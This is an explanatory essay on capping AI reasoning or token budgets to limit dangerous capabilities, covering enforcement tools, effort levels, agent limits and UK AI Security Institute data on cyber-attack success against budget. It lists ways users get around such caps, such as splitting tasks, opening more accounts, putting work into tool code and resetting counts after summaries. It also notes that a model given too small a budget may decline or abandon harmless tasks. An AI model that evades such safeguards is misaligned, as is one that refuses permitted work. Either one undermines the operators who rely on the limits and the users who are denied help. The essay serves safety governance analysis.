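# Reasoning budgets as a control on dangerous AI capabilities

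## What a reasoning budget is and why it is proposed as a safeguard

A reasoning budget is a limit on the computation a language model may use to work out an answer. Companies that run models set these limits mainly to save time and money. Writers on AI governance have also described limits of this general kind as a possible safeguard. A model is weaker when it can use less computation, so its operator might restrict its most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons, by lowering the limit.

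### How computation buys better answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Producing each token takes computation. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. For years developers improved models mainly by spending more on training. They then began training reasoning models, which write out their working at length before giving a final answer. This working may contain plans, calculations, checks, false starts and corrections. Its tokens are called reasoning tokens, and the user often never sees them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that this use of inference compute has brought substantial gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding.

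Longer reasoning is only one way to spend inference compute. A model can also attempt a problem several times and choose the most common answer, or it can use tools, running a program, reading the result, changing its plan and running another, perhaps for hours. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that a mathematics leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone may reward longer reasoning or repeated attempts without anyone noticing. A reasoning budget in the narrow sense limits reasoning tokens, while one in the broad sense limits all inference compute.

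How much does the extra computation buy? The philosopher Toby Ord offered a rule of thumb in an essay for a research organisation, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Count both kinds of compute in powers of ten, and then:

effective scale = powers of ten of training compute + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference compute

If a developer spent 10²⁴ operations training a model and an operator runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. Cutting inference compute to a hundredth lowers the exponent by 1.4, which is like going back to a model with about one twenty-fifth of the training compute. These estimates call for caution. Ord himself warned that such formulas can hide how much the benefit depends on the task. He also noted that many methods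 reach a plateau beyond which more computation adds nothing, which means that a cut within that range doesn't reduce performance.

### Who sets the limit, and on what

The operator is whoever runs a model for users and sets its limits, whether that is the developer, a cloud host, or a business with a product built on someone else's model. Tools for enforcing a reasoning budget already exist. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, part of the chip maker's documentation for its model-serving software, describes a counter that runs while the model is reasoning. When the count reaches the budget, the software forces the model to stop reasoning and start its answer, which is why NVIDIA calls the limit a hard one. NVIDIA says the limit is useful for controlling delay and cost.

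A limit of this sort is a per-request cap, which applies to one request and resets with the next. A cumulative cap limits the total that a task, an account or a customer uses over time. Under a per-request cap of 10,000 reasoning tokens, a user who sends a hundred requests can use a million tokens. A cumulative cap of 200,000 stops the same user after twenty requests of 10,000 tokens each. Some operators also offer effort levels, such as low, medium and high, which adjust how much the model reasons without fixing a number of tokens.

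### The case for budgets

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Better reasoning plausibly makes misuse worse, since a model that reasons well about permitted problems will also reason well about forbidden ones. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models as dual-use for this reason, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says more inference compute may raise the potential for misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Both papers present this as an expectation.

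Individual requests can also be dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful ends. A request to analyse a software flaw may come from the engineer who has to repair it or from someone who wants to break in, and the wording may be identical. A model that refuses gives the engineer no help, but one that answers without limits gives the intruder full help too. A budget lets the operator choose a level of help between these two.

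Reasoning budgets are also attractive because they can be changed quickly, whereas retraining a model is slow and a developer who discovers a dangerous ability needs a way to respond by the next day. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical incident in which a company responds to misuse without retraining its model. The company raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send. Automated agents running on the model, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, become usable. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise the government of a small country, and a separate network of agents is found searching for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the hourly limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It identifies the culprits,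 adds further restrictions and tracking, and lifts the hourly limit some months later.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted partial measures of this sort partly because it is so hard for a company to shut a model down. A shutdown breaks the products that customers have built on the model and sends those customers to competitors, so the company has a strong reason to wait for more evidence. A milder restriction disrupts customers less, so the company can impose it earlier, even as a precaution, and remove it if the alarm proves false.

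The limit can also vary by user and by topic. *Structured access* (2022) described how a developer that hosts its own model can offer different levels of access to different kinds of users, with a quota on how often each may query the model. A reasoning budget would extend this idea to the amount of reasoning the model does for each reply. An operator could give a hospital's security team the full budget and an anonymous account a small one, or reduce the budget for virology but not for poetry.

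Finally, a budget might have little effect on most legitimate users. According to Ord, extra inference compute helps most with tasks that people would have to reason through methodically, or that would take them a long time. Explaining to a student what a computer virus is takes very little compute, while finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a large program may take a great deal. If dangerous tasks mostly require long reasoning, a modest budget would let a model answer the student's question but not carry out the attack.

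A related technique offers some evidence that a control can restrict a model on hard tasks while largely preserving its performance on easy ones. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies the security principle of least privilege, which is to grant each request only the access it needs, to a model's internal computations. The method rewrites some of the large tables of numbers that make up the model as sums of ordered components, and a setting *g* keeps only the first *g* components. Lowering *g* shrinks the set of computations the model can perform, and raising it again restores them. The method was tested on Pythia-1B, a small model, which had to judge whether the brackets in a string balance. At moderate settings, accuracy stayed close to full on easy cases but fell sharply on hard ones. Matching brackets is very different from virology, however, and the method restricts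 a model's internal computations rather than the number of tokens it can use.

Rauba and colleagues object to budgets because varying the compute "preserves the model's function class", meaning that the model can in principle still do everything it could do before. This objection is serious but not decisive, because the risk depends on whether an intruder can get at an ability through the operator's service, and how hard that is. The same question applies to Rauba and colleagues' own method, and they concede that determined prompting or further training may recover the abilities it suppresses.

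### Who proposes it, and who supplies the premises

O'Brien and colleagues propose limits as a response to dangerous models, including caps on the number of prompts and smaller context windows (the context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once). They were writing in 2023, before reasoning models, so a cap on reasoning tokens extends their idea but was not part of their proposal. They confine the proposal to models that users reach through an interface, since a developer can hardly enforce limits on a model that others have downloaded. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adopted their categories and listed how to choose between milder and stronger corrections as an unsolved technical problem.

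A more recent proposal, in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), comes closer. Ansari classifies twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use, including quotas on requests, tokens or compute. Ansari describes these quotas as a means of "capability throttling" and observes that changing a quota changes the available inference budget without new infrastructure. All four providers in the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business) already use quotas for billing, preventing abuse and allocating capacity. They also count reasoning tokens, which Ansari classifies separately as monitoring. A reasoning budget against misuse would combine quotas with this token counting. Ansari rates quotas as deployable today, but the rating means only that the commercial systems for them exist, not that those systems stop a determined adversary.

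Ord supplies premises for the case for reasoning budgets but does not propose them as a safeguard. He examines how AI governance changes when developers improve performance by spending more each time someone uses a model. One consequence is that customers can buy more capability. An operator can spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question, and OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute. In Ord's view, users were no longer all getting much the same assistant. This supports the case for budgets because the capability a user receives has become a quantity that the operator is in a position to control.

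Ord also considered models that the operator does not control. These include open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run them. If good performance takes vast amounts of inference compute, then whoever downloads such a model, or steals a closed one, still has to pay to run it. In February 2025 Ord concluded that open-weight models could therefore become much less valuable to their users and also less dangerous. He softened this claim when he revised the argument that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), written for GovAI, another research organisation. He also added the caveat that the huge bill for using a model at scale does not apply to someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to get hold of chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling increases the number of models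 that are good enough for that person's purpose.

If strong performance is expensive, a terrorist group that stole a leading model might lack the money and hardware to get much work out of it, whereas a state would not. This may be true of a long campaign, but it is less clearly true of a single task. The expense can also fall. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which presents a method for getting the same accuracy from fewer tokens, acknowledges that cheaper reasoning may lower the cost of misuse. The argument about expense therefore lends reasoning budgets some support, but it concerns a different barrier, since an operator's budget can limit reasoning however much the user is willing to pay.

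### Four conditions

The case for budgets as a safeguard depends on four conditions.

1. The limit must bind.
2. The harmful task must need more than the limit allows.
3. The limit must fall on the right requests.
4. The user must have no cheap way to recover what the operator withholds.

A limit binds when it stops a model that would otherwise have kept reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two experiments. In one, raising a cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none, so the lower cap had been cutting the model off. In the other, raising a cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved none of 1,319 answers, made one worse, and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens, so the higher cap did not bind in practice. Whether a cap binds also depends on the model. The newsletter The Kaitchup reports that Gemma 4 often reasons for fewer than 20,000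 tokens while Qwen3.6 can easily pass 100,000, so a cap of 50,000 would rarely affect Gemma 4 but would regularly interrupt Qwen3.6. Asking for short reasoning in the prompt may not bind at all, since the model may not comply.

A cap can limit how much a model reasons without preventing harm. A model's capability curve for a harmful task is its success rate plotted against the compute it may spend. A cap helps only where that curve is still rising. If the task mainly requires recalling a fact, or if the curve flattens well below the cap, the model can still do the harm within its budget.

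If an operator lowers the reasoning budget for everyone, the model becomes less useful to engineers as well as to intruders. The operator could lower it only for risky requests, but would then need a way to recognise them, which is hard when requests are dual-use.

A user who runs into a limit may try to get around it by asking again, dividing the task into harmless-looking parts, opening a second account or turning to another model. A reasoning budget need not prevent all of these workarounds, but they must require enough time, money or skill to matter to an attacker.

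A safeguard that meets only three of these four conditions may protect very little, so each condition needs its own evidence. The discussion below takes them in order, starting with how an operator enforces a limit.

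## How a budget is set and enforced

An operator can limit a model's reasoning by having software count the tokens and stop the model at the limit, or by training or instructing the model to stop by itself. Only the first method guarantees that the model stays within the budget. Training and instructions change how long the model usually reasons, which may be enough to control spending but is a weak basis for a safeguard.

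### Stopping the model from outside

Reasoning models separate their reasoning from their answer with an opening and a closing marker. Before writing each token, a model scores every possible next token, and the software running it picks one with a high score. Once the model has used up its budget, NVIDIA's token limiter overrides the scores so that the closing marker has to come next.

By default, the limiter allows up to 10% extra so that the model can finish its sentence, so a budget of 1,000 tokens can stretch to 1,100 but no further. But the limiter turns off after forcing the closing marker. One of NVIDIA's examples sets a reasoning budget of 25 tokens and an output limit of 1,000, which leaves roughly 975 tokens for the visible answer.

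In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems, then controlled the length of its reasoning from outside, a method they called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, they blocked that marker and inserted the word "Wait", after which the model often corrected a mistake.

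The researchers also tried stating a limit in the prompt, using 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Budget forcing kept every test run within its limit, while a limit stated in tokens held in 40% of runs and one stated in reasoning steps held in 60%. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the reasons for the failures are informative. The model could not count its own tokens reliably, even after training to do so. When the limit applied to steps of about 100 tokens each, the model responded to a lower limit by writing fewer but longer steps, so the total number of tokens hardly changed.

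When software cuts off a model's reasoning through budget forcing, the model still answers, based on whatever it has worked out so far. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) point out in *L1* that the cut often falls in the middle of a step and makes the answer less accurate. But a cut can occasionally help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a cap of about 30,000 tokens slightly raised their model's scores, because it forced a model stuck in a loop to stop and guess.

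OpenAI lets customers cap the total tokens a model generates for a response, including hidden reasoning, visible text and formatting. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the customer may receive no visible answer and still pay for the reasoning, so OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. As a safeguard, this kind of cap may leave an attacker with no answer, whereas budget forcing gives the attacker a guess that may be good enough. However, the cap affects engineers with legitimate requests in the same way.

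### Training a model to meet a stated length

Aggarwal and Welleck wanted a model that could plan its reasoning to fit a limit. They took a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and added to each mathematics problem an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model with this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |tokens requested − tokens written|

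A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. The correct answer scores higher unless it misses by more than 3,333 tokens, so training rewards a correct answer that is much too long over a wrong one of the right length. A second version treats the requested length as a maximum. The penalty for exceeding it is also gradual, and Aggarwal and Welleck set it so that a correct answer slightly over the limit still scores higher than a wrong one.

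On mathematics, the average length came within about 3% of the target. On tests of law-school reasoning, graduate science and general knowledge, which were not part of this training, it missed by 20% to 40%. The 3% figure uses the average over a whole set of problems, so an answer that runs 500 tokens over cancels out one that falls 500 short. Individual answers usually came close to the target too, but an operator who needs a maximum has to worry about the longest ones.

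The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a later use of the method on a larger model, trained with the same two rewards and limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Whatever its size, a model trained this way still determines when it stops. An operator can combine the training with a hard cap, so that the training produces coherent short answers and the cap stops any overruns. When Muennighoff and colleagues added budget forcing to a token limit stated in the prompt, the share of runs within the limit rose from 40% to 100%.

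### Effort levels

Commercial interfaces have been moving from token limits to levels of reasoning effort. In 2025, Anthropic instructed customers in its *extended thinking* guide to set a maximum number of tokens for internal reasoning. It later began to phase out this setting in favour of effort levels, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. On Google Cloud, Gemini models before Gemini 3 accept a number of tokens, which Google describes as a soft upper limit. For Gemini 3 and later models, customers choose a level instead, and the default for Gemini 3 is high.

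OpenAI has seven reasoning effort levels, from none to max, although each model supports only some of them. The level guides how much the model reasons, and the model also adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Anthropic's *Effort* page calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude models still reason about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than at higher levels. This lets customers save money without doing badly on hard problems, but it makes effort levels less suitable as a safeguard, because hard problems are where the operator wants to limit the model. The wording of a request can also offset some of the effect of a low level. Anthropic advises customers who must keep Opus 4.7 at low effort to tell it when a task needs careful, multistep reasoning.

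Developers have reported much larger departures. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a second poster reproduced a case in which GPT-5.4, set to do no reasoning, used its entire output limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The same request worked through another OpenAI interface. In *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, set to low, used about 64,000 reasoning tokens on trivial prompts and produced no answer. The Gemini report is unconfirmed, and both reports probably describe faults. In the GPT-5.4 case, the hard limit on output still held when the effort setting failed.

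The meaning of an effort level can also change before a request reaches the model. Many customers use models through an intermediary, such as Vercel, whose gateway may translate max into the next level down when it passes a request to a different provider. *How to Use Reasoning with the Chat Completions and Responses API*, from the cloud host DigitalOcean, converts each level into a share of the customer's output limit: 20% for low, 50% for medium, 80% for high and 95% for max. With an output limit of 8,192 tokens, high allows about 6,550 tokens of reasoning. If the customer raises that limit tenfold and the model supports it, low allows about 16,400. Under this scheme, an operator who restricted customers to low effort would therefore do little to limit their reasoning if they could still set the output limit.

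### Reasoning outside the hidden section

Even if a hard cap on hidden reasoning works perfectly, the model can still write out its working in the visible answer, as language models did before reasoning models existed. Aggarwal and Welleck compared their model with an ordinary Qwen model, which wrote an average of 752 tokens per mathematics problem and scored 41%. A cap on hidden reasoning would not have limited any of that working. Lowering the effort level may not help either, since Anthropic warns that it does not reliably shorten Claude Opus 5's visible responses.

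A model with tools can also work outside the reasoning that precedes its answer. Some of OpenAI's models reason between tool calls, and a model can put plans and calculations into the code it sends to a tool. That code may then test thousands of possibilities without using any reasoning tokens.

By default, OpenAI feeds the available reasoning from earlier turns back into its GPT-5.6 models, so a second request can continue where the first stopped. OpenAI also offers a pro mode that puts more model work into a single answer. Customers choose it separately from the effort level, so a limit on effort alone would not prevent them from using it.

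Hiding a model's reasoning does not limit it. Vercel tells customers that omitting reasoning from a response does not turn off the internal reasoning, and Docker, whose software runs agents on other companies' models, warns that older OpenAI models reason internally even when a customer sets the thinking budget to none. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish capping the work that enters an expensive stage from capping only the results that leave it. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a method that capped only the results, generating answers repeatedly and keeping those that fell below a limit. At the tightest limit, 3,500 reasoning tokens, this took an average of 655 attempts per answer, so the total computation was far greater than the length of the kept answers would suggest.

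Token counts may also become less informative. *Efficient Inference for Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys experimental methods in which a model carries out intermediate steps in its internal representations instead of writing them down. With one such method, a version of the old GPT-2 model solved 34.1% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems using an average of 8.2 tokens. That score is poor by current standards, and the models in these experiments are mostly small, but an operator of such a model would have to limit computation directly.

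For today's commercial models, an effective limit must count hidden reasoning, visible text, tool calls and tool results together. It must also include any other models the model calls, and the count must continue across turns. Computation inside a tool needs a separate limit.

### Limits on agents

An agent is a model that keeps using tools in a loop until it finishes a task. The people who run agents can limit the tokens, turns, time or money that a run uses. Docker gives an example that stops a run when its agents together pass 50 cents, 100,000 tokens or ten minutes. Runs without a declared budget are unlimited. Tracking what a run uses is routine. For example, Anthropic's software for building agents ends each run with a message that gives the tokens used, the cost and whether the run hit a limit.

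A limit on turns is the easiest to get around, because an agent can do more in each turn, much as Muennighoff and colleagues' model wrote longer steps. The amount of computation a time limit allows depends on how fast the hardware is and how many agents work at once. A spending limit becomes looser whenever tokens get cheaper. The number of tokens tracks computation more closely than turns, time or spending do, though a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

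Some limits on agents are only advice to the model. Anthropic's *Task budgets* page describes a countdown that the model can read as it works. In its example, a customer asks for a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The first three turns use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens, leaving 81,000. The second turn's total includes 2,800 tokens of tool output. The customer's program resends the whole conversation every turn, but the countdown includes each part only once. The model may still exceed the budget, and the only hard limit is on each request's output. If the budget is far too small for the task, the model may decline to start, attempt a smaller task or stop early. This can look like a refusal even when the task is harmless.

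An agent on a long run would eventually fill the model's context window, so software replaces its earlier work with a short summary and the agent continues from there. Liu and colleagues describe a method, InftyThink, that does the same with reasoning, dividing it into segments of limited length and summarising along the way. A cap on each segment therefore does not by itself limit the total amount of reasoning.

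Summaries can also reset the count. After a summary, Anthropic's server no longer has a record of how much of a task budget the agent has used, so the countdown returns to the full amount unless the customer's program reports what remains. A customer trying to save money has good reason to report this honestly, but an attacker doesn't, so for the budget to work as a safeguard, the operator would have to keep the count.

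Anthropic also offers a spending limit that its servers enforce. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates it by giving an agent ten cents to research a market. The agent made 11 tool calls and stopped at 12 cents rather than ten, because the software checks the total between requests and lets the current one finish. The agent's files and conversation stayed intact, so when Avilla raised the limit to $5, it resumed the task and finished at a total cost of $1.83. The limit did stop the agent, but the user it restrained could raise it with one command. It also covers only a single session.

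### Who holds the setting

In the interfaces described above, customers choose the effort level, the output limit, the task budget and the spending limit. Customer control makes sense for managing cost and speed, but it makes these settings useless against misuse because an attacker can select the highest level available. A safeguard needs a limit that the customer cannot raise.

To enforce such a ceiling, the operator's server compares the budget in the request with the operator's maximum and applies the smaller number. NVIDIA's limiter already uses the smaller value when a request contains two different budgets, although both come from the sender. With effort levels, the server could reject any request above the permitted level. Providers already reject some settings, though for allowing too little reasoning rather than too much, as a safeguard would. OpenAI does not allow GPT-6.2 Astra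 to run with reasoning set to none, and Anthropic does not let customers turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5.

Customers cannot change some of the existing upper limits. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, can produce at most 128,000 tokens in one response. But this limit is the same for a poem as for an attack on a computer network, and it resets with each request.

A ceiling's effect also depends on who enforces it. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can fix the effort level so that its users can't change it. This protects the product but does little to stop an attacker who can open an account with the developer and choose the level there. The developer or cloud host would need to enforce the ceiling on its own servers and, to deal with repeated sessions, apply it across each account.

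### Fine control over tokens and over capability

An operator can set a limit of 1,000 tokens or 1,100, and software can enforce either. This does not give the operator equally fine control over what the model can do, because models can perform differently with the same number of tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck compared their trained model with budget forcing applied to the same starting model. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher on mathematics. If an operator had chosen a cap by testing the starting model with budget forcing and later switched to the trained model, the cap would have withheld much less capability than intended.

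Effort levels have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often outperforms earlier models at xhigh, the second-highest level. It also warns that the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produce different amounts of reasoning from those on Sonnet 5, and recommends that customers rerun their tests. An operator who limits cybersecurity requests to low effort could release a new model, leave the rule unchanged and give attackers more capability than the old model had at a much higher setting. To know how much capability a limit withholds, the operator has to measure how often each model succeeds at the dangerous task under that limit.

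## How much capability a smaller budget withholds

In cybersecurity, a model succeeds less often as its budget shrinks, but the decline is gradual and no particular budget makes the model safe. On questions that a model answers from memory, even a large cut makes little difference. Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 2026 AISI published studies of whether ordinary tests underestimate what models can do. It gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow and recorded how often they succeeded as the number of tokens grew. An operator can use the same results to see how much capability a lower limit would remove.

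### What the budgets count

AISI's budgets are millions of tokens because each covers a whole run, in which a model works on one task over many steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The tasks came from software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten runs at each task. In five runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The model could then revise its work or try something different, up to 999 times. The software summarised the conversation whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the test. The paper also includes earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity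 tests, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

These totals include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent's program resends the conversation at every step, so 100 steps with a 100,000-token conversation can use 10 million tokens of input alone. A budget of 10 million tokens therefore allows far fewer than 10 million tokens of reasoning.

In the main tests, McFadyen and colleagues fixed the reasoning budget at 16,000 tokens per model call and varied only the total for the task. Their results are evidence about a cumulative cap on a task, and they don't show what happens when an operator limits the reasoning in a single reply or lowers the effort level.

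A cap on reasoning tokens per reply can have a very different effect from a cap on total tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply because earlier work had reported that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, peaks at that budget. In their own runs, scores on the exam kept rising well past the usual total of 64,000 tokens, as models revised their answers and tried again. If both findings hold, capping reasoning at 16,000 tokens per reply would withhold almost no capability on these questions, while capping the total would withhold a good deal.

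### Success rates in cybersecurity

A few years ago, a cap on a hacking agent's total tokens would have made little difference. Many models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so they stopped making progress long before they ran out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* dates the change to about November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

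AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a 10-million cap would have prevented those solutions in these tests. AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

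Because an attacker's success rate rises with the logarithm of the token budget, the effect of lowering a cap depends on the proportion removed, not on the number of tokens. Lowering a cap from 50 million tokens to 25 million reduces the success rate by about as many percentage points as lowering it from 4 million to 2 million. Removing 2 million tokens from a cap of 50 million would barely change the rate.

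Researchers outside AISI have found a similar pattern. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system improved across the whole range, but the gain from each doubling shrank at larger budgets. Cutting a very large budget may therefore withhold somewhat less capability than a straight line on a logarithmic scale would suggest.

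### A 10-million-token cap, worked through

AISI illustrates why budgets matter in a risk assessment using the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time on 2 million tokens and 30% of the time on 50 million. The figures are hypothetical, but they are enough to work out what a cap between those two budgets would do.

Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 25, which is 4.64 doublings. The success rate rises by 25 percentage points, or about 5.4 points per doubling:

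success rate in % = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million)

A cap of 10 million is five times 2 million, or 2.32 doublings. That is half of the 4.64 doublings, so the model gains half of the 25 points and succeeds 17.5% of the time.

| Cap on the run | Success rate | Share of the successes at 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | 30% | 100% |
| 25 million | 24.6% | 82% |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 58% |
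| 5 million | 12.1% | 40% |
| 2 million | 5% | 17% |

Cutting the budget by four fifths, from 50 million to 10 million tokens, prevents only about two fifths of the successes. The operator can choose any point on this line, so the control is fine-grained in that sense, but no row of the table is a natural place to stop. The formula reaches zero at about 1 million tokens only because it extends a straight line too far. A real curve would probably flatten out as it approached zero. A 17.5% success rate also offers little protection if the attacker can try again.

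The smooth curve is also an average over many tasks. A single task may be impossible below some minimum budget, but the average rises steadily because each increase in budget brings a few more tasks within reach. For an operator worried about one kind of attack, the minimum budget for that attack may matter more than the average.

### Longer attacks need more tokens

The clearest example of such a minimum is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

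AISI's tests are probably the best evidence that a budget can work as a safeguard. A cap of 20 million tokens would have prevented every complete attack, including those by the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, without the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The cap would not have prevented partial attacks, though, and an intruder who already has the passwords may be able to finish by other means. On the other hand, the simulated network was small and had no defenders, so a real attack might take more tokens.

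Above the minimum, more tokens still helped. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this attack and on a shorter one against an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off. Later data in the paper by McFadyen and colleagues include two exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, apparently because it lacked the skill to go further, and Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

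AISI also measures how a budget affects a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For today's best models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% reliability is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Cutting the budget to a twentieth therefore makes the longest tasks a model can reliably complete six or seven times shorter.

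The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others. In its earlier post, AISI said the longest task in this set took 12 hours, and without the 2.5-million cap the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation.

Behind these results is a broader relationship between human time and tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. The results roughly follow a power law:

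tokens needed = constant × (human time)ᵃ, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

When *a* is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens. When *a* is 0.7, it takes about 1.6 times as many. AISI also gives round figures: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These don't fit the formula well. With *a* at 1, an hour-long task should need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but AISI's figures imply roughly 1,000 times as many. AISI hasn't yet published the full analysis, and an operator shouldn't set a cap from these figures.

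The power law would also exaggerate the effect of a cap. If tokens were an agent's only limit, twenty times the budget should let it complete tasks 20 to 70 times as long. The measured increase was only six- or sevenfold, presumably because a larger budget doesn't supply skills that the model lacks. Those missing skills already limit the model, so a cap withholds less capability than the power law predicts.

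*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why models now use more inference compute. They take on longer tasks, and they use more compute for tasks of the same length. AISI's power law concerns longer tasks, while its success curves also reflect extra compute spent on the same task. A cap on inference compute both prevents models from completing the longest tasks in a single run and makes them less likely to succeed at tasks that still fit within the cap.

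### Why the effect differs between subjects

Cybersecurity is among the subjects where capping the reasoning budget withholds the most capability. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets testers usually allow with scores at much larger budgets. Where testers use a range of budgets, the table lists the largest budget in that range.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
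|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

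The two software tests show small gains because their usual budgets were already large. Extra tokens help more when the budget is smaller. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing to the models' scores. All six models had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens, so any cap above that would have barely affected the quality of their medical answers.

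AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes a program to exploit a flaw can run it, read the error if it fails, and use further tokens to try a different approach. A model giving medical advice has no comparable test. The results on Humanity's Last Exam support this explanation. When the software gave models feedback on whether their answers were right, the larger budget added 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 points without that feedback.

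But a lack of feedback can't fully explain the small gain on HealthBench. In half of the runs the model received its score after each answer, and even in those runs the larger budget added only about half a point. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, that the automated grader may have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones, or that their set-up may not have suited the test. Letting a model revise its answer helped, but most of the improvement came within three submissions.

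### Biology and chemistry

Someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon might want a model to recall facts, interpret a scientific paper, plan laboratory work or explain why an experiment failed. A cap on reasoning would probably affect recall least, because recall depends on whether the model learned the fact in training.

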